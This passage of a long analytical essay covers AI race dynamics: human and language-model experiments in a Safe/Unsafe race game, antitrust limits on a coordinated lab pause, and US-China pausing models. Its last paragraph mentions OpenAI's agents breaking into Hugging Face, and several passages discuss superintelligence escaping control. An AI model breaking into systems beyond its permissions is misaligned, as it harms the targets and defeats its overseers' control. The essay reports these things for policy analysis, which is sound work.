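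Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

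Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they weren't. Participants' risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

Earlier events in the race better predicted a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had just done so. If both had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds by about 34%. For a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the first effect would raise that chance to about 65%, and being one step behind would raise it to about 57%.

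The effect of falling behind is the weaker finding, despite the paper's title. The researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when each player's first choice is excluded. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the effect seemed to reverse, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

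The rules also made risk-taking unusually attractive to players who were behind, because only winners could suffer a setback. In a real race, a losing lab could still cause a catastrophe, or its staff could die in one.

We can't tell from the experiment whether secrecy would have been safer, because every player could see their rival's choices and progress. To find out, researchers would have to hide this information from some pairs. The stronger result was that players copied a rival's recklessness, which suggests that revealing careless conduct could encourage more of it.

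### The same race with language models

AI models may increasingly help companies make such decisions, so researchers have had them play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 records of play from seven models with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

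Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This reversal may only mean that players who had already chosen Unsafe were more likely to be in front.

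The prompt affected the models' choices much more than position did. Replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how a leading model would advise a lab, but they are a reason for the lab to word its question carefully.

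### Warnings as advertisements

Someone who warns that AI could end humanity is also saying that AI will be extremely powerful. Investors and governments may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

In the continuing example, a warning slows the race only if it raises a lab's estimate of the loss from catastrophe by a larger proportion than its estimate of the prize. Suppose a lab values the prize at 100 and puts the loss at 300. It will slow down if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will too. After reading a frightening report, the lab raises its estimate of the loss to 500. If nothing else changed, it would need to be only 39% sure. But if the report also leads it to value the prize at 200, it needs to be 83% sure, so it is less willing to slow down even though it is more afraid of the technology.

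Alarm can also create new competitors. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers worried by OpenAI's pace of progress left to found Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay warned that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. He may have sincerely believed what he wrote, but the essay also made a good case for investing in his fund.

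Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the story of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could increase the risk of conflict. Transformer describes how American companies have since used the story to win government contracts and oppose regulation, drawing on later research that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote. A campaign against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, told voters that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

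Safety researchers don't necessarily want a faster race, but their warnings can be used to argue for one. A researcher who says that the first superintelligence could give its owner permanent control of the world may mean that nobody should build it yet, but a defence ministry may conclude that its country has to build it first.

### False alarms about a rival's lead

A government that overestimates its rival may race when it doesn't need to. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

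The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was another false alarm. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev hoped that the Americans would give up a race they seemed to have lost. Instead, the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, when it had 40, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4.

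Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned the truth, though orders placed before then may explain part of this. The episode is therefore good evidence that a bluff can start a race, but much weaker evidence that candour can stop it.

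An honest demonstration can start a race too. President Eisenhower gave America's satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then revived it, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, which did not start a race with the country's rivals. But they chose these cases to illustrate their model, and four or five examples are too few to test it.

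At least one claim about AI resembles the missile gap. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. If governments can't check how far ahead a rival is, companies that want government money have a strong incentive to exaggerate the rival's lead.

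### The prize is no secret

Warnings about AI can alert people to the rewards of winning the race only if they don't already know about them. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Investors have since valued two of the labs at more than a trillion dollars each, and Transformer reports that many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley treat the race with China as a fact. Few of these people need a safety researcher to tell them AI is important. But they may have thought much less about the chance of losing control of it, so a warning could still change their minds about that risk.

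This is a strong reply to people who want researchers to keep quiet about extinction, but it is weaker when a disclosure includes something rivals don't know. Everyone may agree that superintelligence would be valuable, but far fewer people know how soon it might arrive or which methods are working. Competitors who see a successful demonstration learn that they won't be wasting their money if they try the same thing. OpenAI's estimate of the loss at which further transformative abilities might appear also gives them a target.

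Confident forecasts can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can encourage rivals to cut corners by convincing them that a small lead will be decisive. In 2023 they gave the excitement about language models as an example, because experts thought transformative AI was still decades away. That example now looks weak, but even accurate forecasts can make people hurry.

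News of a new AI capability can also lead to restraint. The Mythos disclosure, for example, prompted the Trump administration to control the release of new models. Governments can restrict a frightening capability, whereas a competing lab can only try to match it or slow down.

### What to publish and what to show only to inspectors

A lab could publish its warnings, promises and accident reports while showing its newest capabilities only to inspectors, so that rivals wouldn't learn how close the race was. But if labs published their capabilities only when they were comfortably ahead, rivals would guess that a silent lab had no such lead.

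| Kind of candour | Likely effect on the race | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about risk | Slows it a little | Whether the warning raises the feared loss by a larger proportion than the prize |
| Conditional intentions | Slows it if rivals believe them | Whether rivals want to pace when others do; in a game of chicken, a promise to pace encourages them to race |
| Capabilities | Speeds it up if labs are close and have no agreement; can slow it otherwise | How wide the gap is, how decisive a small lead would be, and whether the labs need the information to enforce an agreement |
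| Conduct | Slows it if it shows that a lab is taking care | Whether rivals respond to news of carelessness by fixing the problem or by cutting corners themselves |

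## Could candid labs agree to slow down, given their investors and competition law?

In April, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked why the few people who run the leading labs couldn't simply agree among themselves to pause. She named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk. If the four decided to pause together, she doubted that anything would stop them. She thought they could surely win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the deal. China's leader would have to agree too, but she questioned why that should be a problem, asking whether none of the four had his phone number or anything he wanted. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, but she didn't feel that they were "bringing their A game".

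She got a partial answer in September. All four publicly favoured a slower pace within a day, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In June Anthropic had already written that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that it could verify this. That is closer to a conditional commitment than anything the chief executives said in September, although Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise.

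### What competition law forbids

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The difficulty comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they won't consider any justification. The two bakers who would both like a day off would probably break the law by agreeing to close on Sundays, and labs that agreed to stop developing and releasing models would be doing much the same thing.

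Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never dealt with the labs. But a lab's lawyers can't count on that, so they have to expect years of litigation, damages of three times the customers' losses, and suits from state attorneys general, who needn't follow the federal government's lead.

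Competition law still allows a lab to slow down by itself, and it allows competitors to lobby together for a new law or do safety research together. Since 1984, Congress has treated registered research ventures more leniently by having courts apply the rule of reason and award only actual damages. None of this covers an agreement between rivals to hold back their products.

### Four ways to pause together

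*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme that ties pauses to test results. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on sale and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. They then investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the models meet an agreed safety standard.

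Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. The antitrust risks in the table follow Felstead's assessment.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Low | Nobody has to pause |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, under a contract with each other | High | A developer could pay the penalty and carry on |
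| Mutual auditor | One auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | Medium | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Very low | It needs a new law |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor best combines what would be useful with what developers might accept. Felstead points out that even with an auditor, one lab's failed test would stop another lab from releasing a product, so a court might still treat the arrangement as an agreement between rivals.

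Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could stay within the law by making their commitments independently and passing warnings through an auditor. When labs report a dangerous capability, they could also avoid saying that they plan to pause or encouraging others to. But a cautious rival would then learn only that the technology is dangerous, and not whether the other lab is about to slow down, which is what it most needs to know.

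Felstead identifies the same conflict in the design of a pause. Firm commitments, notification, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. A contract between two named labs, with a starting date and inspectors, would be strong evidence of one. European law also makes unlawful agreements void, so a lab couldn't collect a penalty through the courts there from a partner that cheated.

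### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs say the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance.

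Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they meant to go ahead regardless. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't claim that the labs invented their fears, and they don't object to the labs asking the government for rules or an exemption.

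The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace for the industry without promising that their own companies would slow down. That vagueness made their statements nearly useless to a rival deciding whether to slow down, but it could help their defence in court, so company lawyers will presumably advise executives to stay vague.

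### Whether the legal risk is large enough to stop them

Suppose subscribers pay the four companies $20 billion a year, and a jury finds that a slowdown cost subscribers a tenth of that. Trebling the loss gives damages of $6 billion a year, or 0.6 on a scale where the whole prize of 100 is worth $1 trillion. Two cautious labs that both switched from racing to pacing would gain 99 each (from −60 to 39), and even two bold labs would gain 27 each (from 20 to 47). These revenue and damage figures are invented, but labs that trusted each other to keep an agreement would still gain from it if the damages were many times larger.

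An injunction could be worse for the labs than damages, because it would require them to abandon the agreement. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges against individuals for serious antitrust violations, which may worry an executive more than a fine worries a company. These risks give the labs a good reason to avoid a private contract, but they are a much weaker reason for people who fear human extinction to stop looking for a lawful alternative.

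### What Washington could permit

The government could reduce the legal risk without new legislation. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would currently challenge a proposed agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against competition after the engineers' case. A favourable letter wouldn't stop a state or a group of subscribers from suing.

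The two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told them that collaboration in AI can be good for competition. It thought the main test should be whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause might well fail that test, even though Mercatus is sympathetic to collaboration.

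The labs have had little encouragement from the administration. Trump rejected their calls for regulation, and in October his officials dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Yet on 29 September Trump got Amodei, Musk, the leaders of Google and Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to sign a joint accord that he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the results.

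These steps don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. But the accord shows that the White House can bring the competitors together to sign an agreement within weeks when it wants to. Grace was right that this part is easy for people with so much power.

### What investors would lose

Investors have the most to lose if their lab slows down alone. If their payoffs resemble the bold lab's, a lab whose rival races gets −18 by pacing and 20 by racing. If both labs pace, each gets 47. Shareholders in ordinary industries often gain when competitors agree to produce less, which is one reason the law forbids such agreements. So investors could in principle support a joint slowdown if they trusted the other labs to keep to it.

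Spending commitments make it harder for labs to agree to slow down. Rugaber and colleagues report that the biggest technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. A lab that has ordered computing power has to pay for it on schedule, even if its next model arrives late. Suppose slowing down costs a cautious lab an extra 10% of the prize's value, or $100 billion if the prize is worth $1 trillion. The lab would then have to be 52% sure that its rival would also slow down, compared with 39% without the extra cost. If the extra cost were more than 47% of the prize's value, the lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Labs could reduce this cost by using the spare chips to serve customers.

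AI shares fell in the week of the September statements, so investors may have expected a slowdown to be expensive. But Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the stock market yet, and the companies whose shares fell may have had more to lose than the labs, especially any that sell them chips or data centres. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a training run in November. Investors may dislike an industry-wide slowdown but not mind a six-week delay by one company.

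Anthropic's listing in November gave it more money to compete with and a share price that its staff and executives can watch every day. OpenAI said it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That spares it from promising growth to new shareholders while it discusses a slowdown, but it still needs private investors, who also want growth. Both labs are public benefit corporations, so their directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit. The law doesn't require either company to race, although investors can make a slowdown unpleasant for a chief executive.

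### Liability for what labs say

A company that misleads its customers or shareholders can be sued, which could make its statements about safety more believable. In the earlier example, a lab's estimate of the chance that a rival was willing to slow down rose from 30% to 42% when the rival announced that it would slow down if others did, because unwilling rivals said the same thing only 60% of the time. If the threat of a lawsuit stopped half of the unwilling labs that would otherwise have lied, the estimate would rise to 59%. But if it also silenced half of the willing labs, the estimate would fall back to 42%, and labs would hear the announcement only half as often as in the earlier example.

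American courts and regulators have started to examine what the labs tell consumers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC announced an investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the day after the White House accord. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes a case about how Anthropic advertised the amount of use customers get from its most expensive plans. A federal magistrate judge in California found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the case proceed.

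That dispute wasn't about safety, but a customer could make a similar complaint about a lab that advertised a safety test and never ran it. Precise claims like this are the easiest to disprove. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a company "takes safety seriously", so a lab that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to stick to vague phrases like that.

Conditional promises carry a second risk, because a lab that sincerely offers to slow down if its rivals do can be punished under antitrust law if a rival accepts. Consumer law can punish a lab that makes the same offer without meaning it. That discourages lying, but antitrust liability may discourage honest labs even more, because they would carry out the agreement.

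### Who should set the pace

Many officials and commentators, including David Sacks, have suspected the labs of regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that these companies want barriers to protect them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

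Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that even well-meaning leaders shouldn't design the limits on their own industry. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring its rivals to adopt practices it already follows, and Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

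That last test isn't a good one, because even a cautious lab needs money if it expects its rivals to keep racing. It would also make OpenAI seem more worried than Anthropic, although Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei.

Karpf is more persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is evidence against Karpf's view so far, but the temptation he describes would take years to have an effect.

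Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of capture. But whether the rules would favour Anthropic depends on how they work. Suppose the leading lab scores 170 on an index of capability and a challenger scores 150. A law banning any model above 180 would let the challenger catch up, but a law banning anyone from improving by more than 5 points a year would let the leader stay 20 points ahead indefinitely. Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress, so Ferguson has some reason for suspicion. Lawmakers could solve much of this problem by exempting companies well behind the frontier from the limit and from expensive audits.

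Karpf wants the state to enforce restraint. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Felstead reaches a similar conclusion because labs that obey a law requiring them to pause are not conspiring. Congress may take years to pass such a law, and developers could lobby to weaken it, but the labs can lawfully ask for it together. If they published the exact limit they wanted, anyone could compare it with what their lobbyists were requesting.

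## Does candour work between the United States and China?

A law passed by Congress could hold every American lab to the same pace, but it wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. American labs and officials would still worry that China was about to overtake them, and their Chinese counterparts have the same worry about America.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this kind of fear in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, a country that arms itself for protection makes its neighbour less safe. The neighbour arms too, and each takes the other's weapons as a sign of bad intentions, even if both only want to be left alone.

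According to Jervis, two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a country that waits to see what its neighbour does may lose everything. The second is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. A country that builds only forts shows that it means no harm, because forts can't be used to invade, while tanks can be used for either purpose. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

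### Forts, tanks and language models

AI research meets the second condition poorly. Training a model to program better for customers also makes it better at hacking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may honestly disagree about who is ahead. Even restraint is ambiguous, since a lab that stops releasing models may still be improving them.

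It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help countries invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The first country to do so could disarm its rival. James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence at these tasks. Others expect spies to copy any advantage before it matters. But if officials in either capital believe the first superintelligence will be decisive, they will act as if AI favours attack.

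American limits on chip sales to China are an example of the dilemma. Supporters see them as defensive, because a longer lead gives American labs more time to work on safety, but the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to keep China weak.

### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would be in each country's own interest. Its model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which remove this risk but slow its progress.

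A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. The results depend on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, can be much larger than 1.
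- Technological uncertainty, σ, is described in the paper as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations, it makes the race depend more on luck.

Let R be the chance that a state's rival would win if both made the same choice. The state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))R − 1

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

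C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)R − 1.

The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome, calculated from these formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | – | 2.6 to 4.9 | Above 4.9 |
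| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | – | Above 3.7 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning gives up little by being careful, so it may pause even while the laggard races. The laggard finds a pause much less attractive, because its best chance of winning is to hurry while the leader is careful. When the leader's chance is 70%, the leader would join a mutual pause if C were above about 0.6, but the laggard would join only if C were above 2.6.

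In the continuing example, C, the loss from catastrophe divided by the value of the prize, is 1 for the bold lab and 5 for the cautious one. Two evenly matched countries would race if they weighed the danger as the bold lab does, but would be in an assurance game (the fourth column) if they weighed it as the cautious lab does. A believed promise to pause can change what the other country does only in an assurance game. In the second and third columns, someone would first have to convince the laggard that a catastrophe would be worse, or losing the race less bad, than it thinks. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched states could agree to pause with C as low as 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ would have about the same effect.

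The paper's use of the word "moratorium" is a little misleading, because when both states pause in its model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, and the leader is still more likely to win. A real halt, in which nobody builds it for decades, would give the laggard more reason to agree and the leader less.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe C is high. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, polls of Americans, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries, including China, signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and polls of Americans don't measure opinion in Beijing.

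### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude more simply that the race is a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game, and cite Jervis for the idea. They think the dangers make the preference for mutual restraint extreme, but that their argument works even if the preference is mild.

Their illustration gives both countries the same payoffs, which hides the main difficulty. A country that is well behind may want to race even at a level of danger that would persuade the leader to stop. Their conclusion is more plausible if superintelligence would probably escape anyone's control, because then it hardly matters who is ahead. It is less plausible if Beijing thinks the technology is fairly safe and that Washington means to use it against China.

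### How much of its lead can America spend?

Dario Amodei wants American labs to slow down only as far as they can without the United States losing its lead. In his November essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He supports safety talks with China but wants to keep the export controls during them. In his September essay, he put global coordination third, after outside evaluators and coordination among democracies, and supported it only "to the extent this is possible".

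On this view, the limit is America's lead, which is six to twelve months at most. Parrack thinks this is the wrong lead to measure, because America's real advantage is in computing power. He estimates that the leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once the two had equally good models. So American labs could use up their lead in models and still keep pace with China using a fraction of their computing power. If China put half its computing power into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left over as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

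Parrack admits that this could fail if China pooled its computers and American companies didn't, or if the export controls stopped working. He also points out that the lead is largely illusory if spies can steal the models, and that the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. A slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security, which could protect some of the lead that slowing down is expected to sacrifice.

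Opponents of a slowdown expect China to use the time to catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America would lose its edge under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, cited Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who has announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

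These critics are probably right that Chinese labs would keep working through an American pause. But judging by the model of two states, their progress might make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose C is 2 for both countries and America has a 70% chance of winning. Both then race, and America's expected payoff is about 0.30. If America paused until China drew level, a mutual pause would become stable and give America 0.50. If they then failed to agree and raced as equals, America would get only 0.13. On these numbers, America should give up its lead if it thinks the chance of a lasting agreement is better than about 45%.

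That chance may not be high. As equals, each country would have to be 79% sure that the other would keep its word before pausing was the better choice. The two cautious labs needed much less trust than that, even though they trust each other much more than the two governments do.

The AI Futures Project's plan to pause early and then negotiate is a more cautious form of this gamble, because Lifland adds a fallback. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down. A pause is a better signal than an essay, because a country that planned to race would lose part of its lead by pausing. The fallback limits that loss but also weakens the signal. Chinese officials might also doubt Washington's sincerity if they learned it was already planning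 ways to slow China down in case the talks failed.

### A halt with inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that America and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades. The researchers estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause on the rest of the world, it might gain a couple of years.

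Their limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are low enough to ban training another model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because otherwise developers could keep improving models within the limits.

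In Jervis's terms, the inspections would let a country prove it was building only forts. America and China could each check the other with their own people and methods, so neither would have to trust a neutral body. Research would be much harder to police, because a few people with a new idea don't need a data centre.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. Losing the lead is probably the hardest part for Washington to accept, though it may be the agreement's main attraction for Beijing.

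In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The table above gives a reason to believe him, since the country that is behind demands more in return for pausing as the leader's advantage grows. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which offers China safety talks while trying to keep it behind. Salib thinks America must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. That would make refusal more expensive, but it would also strengthen the suspicion in Beijing that pacing is an economic weapon.

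### What Beijing made of Amodei's essay

Chinese officials answered Amodei's September essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, wrote in an editorial that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" (quoted in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

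Stan also reports what three Chinese researchers told the newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, noticed that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China eventually but wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". That view of AI companies may explain why a ministry treated a chief executive's essay as American policy.

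Other Chinese experts read the essay as a sign of weakness. According to Qi, they think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down are trying to contain China because they are anxious that it is catching up. A government that believed this would have good reason to speed up.

State media choose which experts to quote, so these remarks show what Beijing wanted to say in public, which may differ from what its officials think. But Xiang's point was fair. In his essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. In early 2025, when DeepSeek's models first attracted wide attention, he had already argued that the company's progress made export controls "even more existentially important", as quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He was equally candid about the danger and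 about wanting to keep America ahead, so it is hard to call the essay a trick, but Beijing paid more attention to the second part.

The essay could not have reassured Chinese officials much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the officials think there is a 30% chance that an American lab wants both countries to slow down on equal terms. A lab that wanted this would certainly call for a slower pace, but a lab that only wanted to hold China back would publish an essay like Amodei's 90% of the time, since the essay asks for chip controls. Reading it should raise the officials' estimate to only 32%. If a lab instead offered to support looser controls in return for Chinese restraint, and a lab that only wanted to hold China back would do that just 20% of the time, the estimate would rise to 68%. Amodei could not honestly make that offer, because he doesn't want China to catch up.

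A lab also can't promise anything on behalf of its government. Even if Chinese officials were certain that Anthropic wanted a mutual slowdown, they would still have to ask whether Trump wanted one too.

Evidence about the technology might be more persuasive across borders than statements of intent. Chinese scientists can read a detailed report of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and test their own models for the same behaviour, without trusting OpenAI's motives. If they found it, their government might put a higher value on C.

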